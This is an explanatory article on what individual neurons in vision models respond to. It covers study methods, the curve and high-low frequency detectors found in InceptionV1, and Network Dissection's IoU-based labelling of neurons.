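# What single neurons in vision models respond to: image features, meanings and absences

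## What a neuron in a vision model is and how it is studied

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input. Some vision models assign the image to a category such as "bedroom" or "ambulance", some match it with a caption, and others turn it into a list of numbers for another program to use. The network has layers of small computing elements, called neurons, between its input and output. Each neuron produces numbers that are high where a certain pattern occurs in the image and low elsewhere. Nobody chooses these patterns, which are a by-product of adjusting millions of numerical weights during training until the network's answers are good. Researchers therefore have to work out afterwards what the neurons respond to. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings by saying that some neurons recognise low-level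 image features and some recognise high-level properties such as meaning, while the activity of others may not relate to any specific image feature.

The study of what single neurons respond to began in neuroscience. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel started recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and their first paper on the work was *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled a cell that had barely responded for hours to a black dot projected into the cat's eye. It fired rapidly when they inserted the glass slide that carried the dot. The edge of the glass had cast a thin straight shadow on the retina, and the cell responded to lines of that orientation. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues searched for the image that most excites a given artificial neuron.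 *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traced strong activations in a trained image classifier back to the pixels that caused them. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined a network trained only to name scenes, such as art galleries and bedrooms. The training data contained no object labels, but of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional stage, fifteen detected buildings and six detected lamps, while another 115 did not detect objects.

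### Neurons in convolutional networks

A convolutional network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A neuron in its first layer has a filter (a small block of weights), a bias (a single number) and a nonlinearity. The network lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. The nonlinearity then turns it into the activation, which is the neuron's output. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces every negative number with zero. The network repeats the calculation with the filter at each position in the image, so one neuron yields a whole grid of activations, its activation map. For neuron $k$ at position $(i,j)$:

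$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

$$a_k(i,j) = \max\big(0,\; z_k(i,j)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the pre-activation, $a$ the activation, $w_k$ the filter, $b_k$ the bias and $x_c$ the $c$-th input grid. In later layers, the input grids are the previous layer's activation maps, so each filter has a separate slice of weights for each neuron in the previous layer.

A small case makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a greyscale image in which black is 0 and white is 1, a bias of −1, and a 3 by 3 filter for vertical edges:

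$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Patch (all three rows alike) | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to light: 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform white: 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Faint edge: 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Light to dark: 1, 0, 0 | −3 | −4 | 0 |

On a uniform patch of any brightness, the left and right columns cancel and the bias makes the total negative. The bias also acts as a threshold, which the faint edge doesn't reach. ReLU outputs zero for each of the last three patches, even though their pre-activations differ tenfold, so researchers sometimes look at pre-activations as well. Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Detectors* for a curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. The neuron's pre-activation averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. The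 most negative values come from curves that face the wrong way, a pattern that ReLU would have hidden by setting those values to zero.

Many cells in the cat's visual cortex behave much like this. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". These cells have regions where light raises the firing rate next to regions where light lowers it, with straight boundaries between them. Diffuse light over both regions at once produced little or no response, as the uniform patch does in the table.

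Studies differ in what they call a neuron. Every position in an activation map shares one filter and one bias, so most studies count the whole map, also called a channel or a unit, as one neuron. Jiang and colleagues, for example, define neurons as "post non-linearity single channel activations". *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, instead uses "neuron" only for a single position in the map. When researchers need one number per image, they usually take the map's highest or average activation.

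Hubel and Wiesel defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina over which one can influence the cell's firing. For an artificial neuron, it is the part of the image that can affect the activation at one position. A first-layer neuron with a 3 by 3 filter has a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A neuron in a second layer of such filters has a field of 5 by 5 pixels, and the field keeps growing with depth, the number of layers between the image and the neuron. In practice, the region that matters is smaller. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues covered small squares of each image, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, the measured fields averaged 72 pixels wide, although the architecture allowed 195.

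The features that neurons respond to also change with depth. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, the second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

### Neurons in vision transformers

The second main design is the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language models. The model cuts the image into square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a token, a vector that represents the patch inside the network. This step is a convolution whose filter is the size of a patch and moves one whole patch at a time (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches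 gives 196 tokens. The model adds a position vector to each token and puts an extra class token in front of them, whose final state serves as the summary of the image.

The tokens then pass through a series of layers, each with two blocks. In the attention block, every token collects a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. The second block is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token and leave the earlier contents in place:

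$$t' = t + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(t)), \qquad t'' = t' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(t'))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales the vector before each block. Each block takes its input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum.

The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. For the token at patch $p$, neuron $k$ computes

$$z_k(p) = b_k + w_k \cdot \mathrm{LN}(t'_p), \qquad a_k(p) = \mathrm{GELU}\big(z_k(p)\big)$$

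and the MLP then adds $a_k(p)\,v_k$ to the token, where $v_k$ is a fixed vector that belongs to the neuron. A transformer neuron thus has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what its activity contributes to the residual stream. It gives one value per patch, so it too has an activation map, though a coarse one of 14 by 14 in the example above. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, or 36,864 in all.

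The nonlinearity here is the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smoother version of ReLU. It multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the pre-activations 2, −1 and −4 from the table, GELU gives 1.95, −0.16 and about −0.0001. A transformer neuron's activation can therefore be slightly negative, but it never falls below −0.17.

Attention connects all the patches from the first layer on, so the receptive field of every MLP neuron can cover the entire image. A high activation at one patch in these maps may therefore be caused by something in another patch.

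### Top-activating images, feature visualisation and ablation

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine for each neuron. In the 2014 study of scene classifiers, Zhou and colleagues gave paid workers the top 60, cropped to the active regions, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. Around 60% of the neurons in each layer passed the study's threshold of 75% of images fitting the theme. Because the method uses real photographs, it shows what activates the neuron in practice, including variety that a single picture would miss. But it does not show which feature of the images causes the activation. For one neuron, Zeiler and Fergus found top images that seemed to have little in common until they traced the activation back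 to the pixels, which highlighted the grass in the background. The InceptionV1 curve neuron has many clocks among its top images, and someone who saw only those images might well call it a clock detector. The top images also show only the neuron's strongest activations. Weaker activations are far more common and may have other causes.

Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Starting from random noise, a program computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Shifting them in the opposite direction instead produces an image that makes the activation as low as possible. Without constraints, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but looks nothing like a photograph, so researchers blur or jitter the image between steps, or restrict the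 search to natural-looking images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that the method establishes a causal link, since everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. This is an advantage over photographs, in which a clock always appears with its curved rim, making it hard to tell which of the two the neuron responds to.

A single optimised image may show only one of several facets of what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose optimised image suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the program had to produce several different images for the same neuron, some showed fur texture but no eyes. Photographs that activated the neuron also suggested that it responded to fur texture, and one of them showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Researchers also disagree about how well such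 extreme images reflect a neuron's behaviour on ordinary ones.

Ablation tests how the rest of the network uses a neuron's output, which neither of the other two methods does. Researchers set the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, and measure how the network's answers change. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a neuron selective for beds from a classifier of 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Earlier ablation work had looked at overall accuracy, found that neurons selective for one class mattered no more than others, and warned that studying them might mislead. Zhou and colleagues reconcile the two results convincingly, since a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06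 points.

Ablation also has limits, one of which is that it does not show what excites a neuron. If removing a neuron has no effect, that is weak evidence about its role, because other neurons may do the same job. In a layer with fifteen building detectors, losing one may hardly matter. A large drop in performance also does not prove that a neuron detects anything in particular. When Jiang and colleagues set a handful of neurons in a vision transformer to zero, its accuracy in naming objects dropped by about 20%, yet those neurons' activity did not track any kind of object.

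### What "this neuron detects X" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that the neuron responds to X, meaning that putting X into an image raises the neuron's activation. Feature visualisation and drawings of X with everything else held constant both support this claim. Even this claim can define X too broadly. Each of the six lamp neurons in the scene classifier responded to a particular type of lamp, so "responds to lamps" is true of all six but overstates the range of lamps each one responds to.

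A stronger claim is that the neuron responds only to X. Top-activating images cannot establish this, even if they all show X, because other kinds of image may activate the neuron more weakly. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and they are one reason some researchers prefer to study directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Olah and colleagues give seven separate lines of evidence for curve detectors, but even there they do not fully exclude a rare second cause of activation.

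The last claim is that the network uses the neuron for X, and it can be false even when the other two are true. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car while recording the classifier's output. The most active neuron in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked whether neurons were spuriously correlated with the output or had a causal role in it, and tested this by removing neurons from another scene classifier. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, out of 512 in the layer, detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop alone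 would show only that the network needs these neurons for ski resorts. Concluding that it uses them as evidence of snow or trees is a further inference, based on the match between what excites the neurons and which scenes the network recognises less accurately without them.

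## Edge, curve and frequency detectors in InceptionV1

The best-documented low-level neurons are in the early layers of InceptionV1, which Google researchers built in 2014 to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. In 2020 and 2021 a group centred on OpenAI published Circuits, a series of articles about these neurons, in the journal Distill. The group sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, using the images that activated each neuron most, feature visualisations and the weights between layers. They spent months on ten curve-detecting neurons, but only a few minutes each on many others.

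### From edges to shapes in five layers

| Layer | Neurons | Main families, with counts where known |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edges and colour contrasts (85% together) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges with either side darker, colour contrasts, coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about 25%), corners, tiny curves, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency (15), black-and-white versus colour (9), early curves, small circles, triangles |
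| mixed3b | 480 | Curve-related shapes (30, of which 10 are curve detectors), object boundaries, fur, eyes, small heads |

The 85% figure comes from Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article on the survey. The counts of curve-related and black-and-white neurons come from *Branch Specialization* by Voss and colleagues (2021).

The edge neurons in the first layer have striped filters (Gabor filters), which almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. ReLU outputs zero for a reversed edge, so detecting it takes a second neuron. Some neurons in the second layer have positive weights from both neurons in a pair, so they respond to the edge whichever side is darker. The third layer combines short edge segments into lines, corners and very small curves. In mixed3a, the neurons that detect black-and-white areas have mostly negative weights from colour neurons, so colour suppresses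 them.

Many neurons detect the same feature as another neuron, but at a different rotation, size or hue (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*). Convolution makes shifted copies unnecessary, but the network has to learn each rotated copy separately. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored copies become more common, such as neurons that detect left-facing and right-facing dog snouts.

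The researchers chose the families, and some are little more than convenient categories. Mixed3b in particular has many neurons with no simple description, including some that respond to parts of animals but also to many other things.

### How curve detectors respond

Each of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b responds to curved lines and boundaries of one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Much of the evidence in *Curve Detectors* concerns one of them, neuron 379. Without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so it included the weak and negative responses that a gallery of top images leaves out.

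The labels separated well by activation. Strong activations came from clear curves, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. But Cammarata had seen no curve in many images that activated the neuron. To find out why, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. These products show how much each input raised or lowered the pre-activation. Images synthesised from them revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. After labelling hundreds of pictures, he had also begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions. Labelling error is therefore a plausible explanation, but the method draws whatever affected the neuron, so it cannot show that an independent observer would call the result a curve.

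A sceptic could also point out that strong activations are very rare. Positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so most of them are weak, and a plot of how often each level occurs barely shows the range in which the neuron is selective. *Curve Detectors* therefore weights each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, which gives its share of the neuron's average output:

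$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability density of activation $a$. If positive activations have an exponential distribution with mean $s$, only 5% of them exceed $3s$, but these contribute 20% of the total activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output. The article attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake.

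Artificial drawings avoid the labelling problem, because whoever draws a curve knows its exact shape. The researchers drew curves of many orientations and radii, and some of them raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Colour made little difference, and neither did filling the shape. They then replaced the curves with angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line was tangent to its usual curve, and most strongly when both were. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. This helps explain why straight edges activate the neuron weakly, because a straight edge is the limit of a curve as its radius grows.

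The drawings also showed that barely noticeable changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations. Edge neurons have the same weakness as early as the second layer.

To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector. Its activation fell as the next detector's rose. Each neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its response against orientation, has a single bump, and the bumps are spread around the full circle. They are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps that other neurons help to fill by responding to curves in two orientations.

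Curve detectors are also excited by short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the researchers call combing. Its cause is unknown, but it may come from common objects such as spoked wheels and clock faces, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors. A neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex may show a similar effect, since a circle with lines sticking outwards was among its strongest stimuli.

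### How the network builds a curve detector

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. Those in conv2d2 respond to small curves, and weakly to the same curves turned by 180 degrees. The early curve detectors in mixed3a also have this weak response to turned curves, but the ones in mixed3b do not.

The weights suggest how the network removes it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the connections between early and late curve detectors, each of which is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the two neurons have similar orientations, the positive weights trace out a curve, so the late detector adds up evidence for short, correctly oriented pieces along a longer curve. The weights along the curve are negative when the orientations are opposite.

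As a simplified example, suppose that a late detector checks five points along an arc, with a weight of 1 for an aligned piece, a weight of −1 for an opposed piece and a bias of −2. A complete arc gives a pre-activation of 5 − 2 = 3. A straight edge that matches the arc at only two points gives 0, and an arc that bends the opposite way gives −7. After ReLU, only the complete arc produces any output. Without the negative weights, opposed pieces could not lower the detector's pre-activation. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* points out that about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative, so an account that covers only how parts excite a feature is incomplete.

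In the real circuit, the curve detectors also receive input from earlier line detectors and through many small weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues do not know. The 5 by 5 grids are an approximation, because the network compresses the previous layer's output into fewer channels before applying the larger filter. To produce the grids, the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them.

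The pattern of weights also rotates with the detector. If $W_{a\to b}$ is the grid from early neuron $a$ to late neuron $b$, and $T$ rotates a neuron's orientation, then approximately

$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

where the grid itself turns by the same angle. What matters is thus the angle between the two neurons. Nobody built this symmetry into InceptionV1, although the four detectors that Olah and colleagues use to illustrate it are ones they selected for clean weights and even spacing.

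If this account of the wiring is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector without training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a gallery of top-activating images, which cannot reveal a mistake about how the neuron works. A wrong theory of the wiring would probably have produced a network that failed on the drawings. The result shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else, since drawn curves are far simpler than photographs.

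The outgoing weights fit the same account, since curve detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes in the next layer. These weights show where the output goes, but measuring how much the network's final answer depends on it would take ablation. The label "curve" also becomes harder to apply from this layer on. *Curve Detectors* concludes that neuron 406 in mixed4a is better described as a detector of tilted circles than of upward-facing curves, though it accepts that the choice is partly subjective. The neuron also responds at two other angles, which was puzzling until its top-activating images showed the rims of cups and pans seen from the side.

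### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen neurons in mixed3a show that researchers can recognise features they did not already expect. Curve detectors left this in doubt, because people knew about curve-detecting cells in animals before anyone looked for them in InceptionV1. The fifteen neurons respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other. They are called high-low frequency detectors because fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes over short distances.

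*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that many of the images that most activate these neurons show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the metal lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others have no blurred background, including one of a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen, so the neurons do not simply detect the edges of objects. The researchers also made artificial patterns with a different frequency on each side, and varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

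Their wiring is simpler than that of the curve detectors. The strongest inputs fall into two groups, one that responds to high frequencies and one that responds to low frequencies, and all the detectors draw on the same two groups. In simplified form, the pre-activation of a detector with orientation $\theta$ is

$$z_\theta(p) = b + \sum_{\delta} s_\theta(\delta)\,\big[H(p+\delta) - L(p+\delta)\big]$$

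where $H$ and $L$ are the activity of the high- and low-frequency groups, $p$ is the position and $\delta$ an offset from it. The weight $s_\theta$ is positive on the side where the neuron responds to detail and negative on the other. Fine texture everywhere therefore cancels out, as does blur everywhere. To check that the groups deserve their names, the researchers showed them patterns of a single frequency. Their responses depended on the frequency and mostly ignored the angle.

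High-low frequency detectors probably help the model find where one object ends and another begins. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b that they connect to most strongly, eight help detect boundaries. A neuron for vertical boundaries, for example, is excited by a change of frequency across a vertical line, whichever side has the higher frequency. It also takes input from detectors of edges and colour contrasts. Negative weights can also help by marking regions where an object should continue without a break.

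### Selection by hand and evidence from other networks

The ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up about 3% of the 736 neurons in mixed3a and mixed3b. Researchers chose them for detailed study because they looked interesting, so those studies cannot show that a typical neuron is as easy to understand. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned directions, and found that some neurons people could not interpret help represent features that people can interpret.

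Voss and colleagues also have evidence that the families exist in the network and not only in the eyes of the people who named them. Most of InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b sit in one branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of landing there, the probability that all 30 would do so is $(96/480)^{30}$, or about $10^{-21}$. All nine black-and-white versus colour neurons in mixed3a sit in a branch of 32 neurons out of 256. Both branches use larger filters than their neighbours, but this does not fully explain the grouping, because the two have the same filter size and one collected colour neurons while the other collected curves. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the finding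 to later layers, where the corresponding branches progress from animal parts in specific positions to specific animals.

Low-level families also recur in other convolutional networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet (a classifier from 2012), VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, and saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places. In 2020 they called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet done enough work comparing networks. They wrote that researchers would ideally show that the same features, not just correlated ones, exist in many networks and are connected by the same pattern of weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly meets that standard. It reports the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3, the weights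 again combine a high-frequency group with a low-frequency one.

Entezari and Bair (2019) had already reached a similar result by a different route. They started from cells in the macaque cortex that respond selectively to blur, and presented AlexNet with the simple shapes used in earlier experiments on the animals. Many of AlexNet's neurons were selective for blur, and a prominent group responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. Entezari and Bair also suggest that these neurons help to separate objects from their surroundings. Their agreement with the Circuits work is meaningful evidence because they began with a question about monkeys, before the Circuits articles appeared.

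Olah and colleagues also trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It learned counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors, even though its accuracy was very poor. This supports the idea that rotated families are useful for this kind of task, but the training images and much of the architecture were unchanged.

Vision transformers are a harder test, since attention lets them combine distant patches from the first layer on. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared VGG-19 with three transformers: the image half of CLIP (which matches images with captions), DINO-v2 (which learns from images without labels) and iGPT (which generates images). They took 5,640 photographs of textures and used three algorithms to produce artificial versions, from coarse black-and-white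 patterns to realistic coloured ones. They found each image's nearest neighbour according to a layer in one model, then checked how near that neighbour was according to a layer in another. A score of 0 means the two layers group images in unrelated ways, and a score of 1 means one layer perfectly predicts the other's nearest neighbours.

The transformers agreed closely with one another on every kind of texture, despite being trained on different tasks. VGG-19 agreed with them only weakly on the artificial textures, even those generated from its own activations. Its agreement score with the transformers rose to about 0.5 for the original texture photographs and 0.75 for photographs of objects. In a separate experiment, 51 people picked the odd texture out of three, and the transformers' representations predicted people's performance better than VGG-19's did.

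These results make it risky to assume that a transformer handles texture as a convolutional network does. But they provide little evidence about individual early neurons, because de Paolis and colleagues compared whole layers and reported the best-matching pair of layers at any depth. A transformer could contain curve detectors much like those in VGG-19 and still group textures differently.

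## Network Dissection: matching neurons to labelled concepts

The Circuits researchers spent months on ten neurons, but the last convolutional layer of a large image classifier can have 2,048. Paying people to name what each neuron responds to, as the 2014 study of scene classifiers did, becomes expensive at that scale. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this naming in *Network Dissection*. Their program compares the places where a neuron is active with the places where people have marked a concept such as "dog" or "striped". It scores every pairing of neuron and concept, and names each neuron after the concept that fits best. Researchers can also use the scores to compare whole layers and networks.

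### How the method labels a neuron

The concepts come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), a dataset that the team assembled from five existing collections of annotated images. It has six kinds of label:

| Kind of label | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
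| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

There are 1,197 concepts in all, fewer than the sum of the counts in the table, presumably because some words appear under more than one kind. Most labels cover exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

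To score neuron $k$, the program first runs every Broden image through the network and collects the neuron's activations at all positions. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of them exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each neuron has its own threshold, so a neuron whose output is generally weak is not at a disadvantage.

The activation map is much coarser than the image. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, for example, the map for a 224-by-224-pixel image has only 14 by 14 values, so each value stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The program enlarges the map to the size of the annotations by interpolating between neighbouring values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.

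Finally, the program compares the mask with $L_c(x)$, the pixels that Broden labels with concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same kind as $c$. If the score is above 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector of the concept. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the one with the highest score. Bau and colleagues rate a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its neurons match, so ten dog neurons add only one. The 0.04 cut-off is arbitrary, but using other values changed the counts without changing the ranking of the networks. Other papers, including *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their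 Internal Representations* (2022), adopted both the 0.5% and the 0.04.

### What an IoU score leaves out

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 500 pixels, a concept covers 1,000, and they share 200. Together they cover 500 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,300 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,300, or about 0.15. That is almost four times the cut-off, yet 300 of the mask's 500 pixels lie outside the concept, and the mask misses 800 of the concept's 1,000 pixels. The score doesn't show what the neuron was responding to in those 300 pixels.

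Very different neurons can also have the same IoU. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) recommends reporting other measures alongside it. Two of them distinguish the cases below. Activation coverage is the share of the mask that lies on the concept, and detection accuracy is the share of the concept that lies in the mask.

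| Mask | Concept | Shared | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.15 | 40% | 20% |
| 200 | 1,300 | 200 | 0.15 | 100% | 15% |
| 1,300 | 200 | 200 | 0.15 | 15% | 100% |

The neuron in the second row is active only on the concept but misses most of it, perhaps because it responds to one part, such as a dog's nose. The neuron in the third row is active on the whole concept but also on much else.

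The fixed threshold also limits the score a concept can reach. Every mask covers about 0.5% of the dataset, so if a concept covers a share $f$ of the pixels, its best possible score is roughly $0.005/f$ for a common concept and $f/0.005$ for a rare one. A colour that filled more than an eighth of all pixels could not reach 0.04 even if the neuron responded to nothing else, and neither could an object that filled less than 0.02% of them. The exact limits vary because the sums leave out images without labels of the right kind.

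A neuron with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found a neuron in a VGG-16 scene classifier that matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. Its highest activation in each image separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A coarse mask rarely follows an airplane's outline, which lowers the IoU but does not matter for detecting whether an image contains one. A higher IoU also does not guarantee that a neuron responds only to the labelled concept. In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a neuron labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144 was active on white ellipsoids as well as jets, and one labelled "dog" with an IoU of 0.152 also responded to horses.

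A neuron can also score badly because Broden has no label for what it detects. This could happen to the curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, since Broden's six kinds of label do not include simple shapes or changes of focus.

### Results by layer, architecture and training task

The labels confirm that features become more complex with depth. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors of objects and parts appear by the fifth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, counts the neurons that people could describe. Colours account for 36 of the 57 in the first layer and objects for two. In the fifth layer, colours account for 12 of the 194 and objects for 114. The 2020 study located the change more exactly in VGG-16. Neurons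 in its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part, while those two layers earlier matched 28 classes of object and 25 kinds of part.

ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks tended to have more unique detectors, but differences in layer size make the networks hard to compare. ResNet-152 has four times as many neurons in that layer as VGG-16, which had the most unique detectors relative to layer size. Zhou and colleagues also widened the fifth layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 neurons to 768, which added many unique detectors but barely changed accuracy. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few more detectors.

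The training task had a large effect on the number of unique detectors. Networks trained to name scenes in the Places collections had more than networks trained to name objects in ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that object detectors are useful for recognising scenes because a scene contains several objects. Broden may also favour scene-trained networks, since all its scene labels and many of its object labels come from a collection of scene photographs.

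The researchers also tested networks trained without human labels, on tasks whose answers come from the data itself. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. Another that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame had detectors for cars and heads, which are both common sources of sound. These results fit the hypothesis that neurons come to represent whatever helps with the training task.

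Retraining a network on a new task changes what some of its neurons detect. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet classifier to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its fifth layer kept their labels. Among the others, one that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. The old and new concepts often had a similar shape, texture or colour, so the network seems to have reused features it had already learned.

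### How often people accept the labels

Bau and colleagues asked paid raters to check the labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each neuron, a rater saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only neurons for which raters had accepted an earlier description written by a person. The program's labels competed with those human descriptions:

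| Layer | Neurons with an accepted human description | Human description fits | Program's label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

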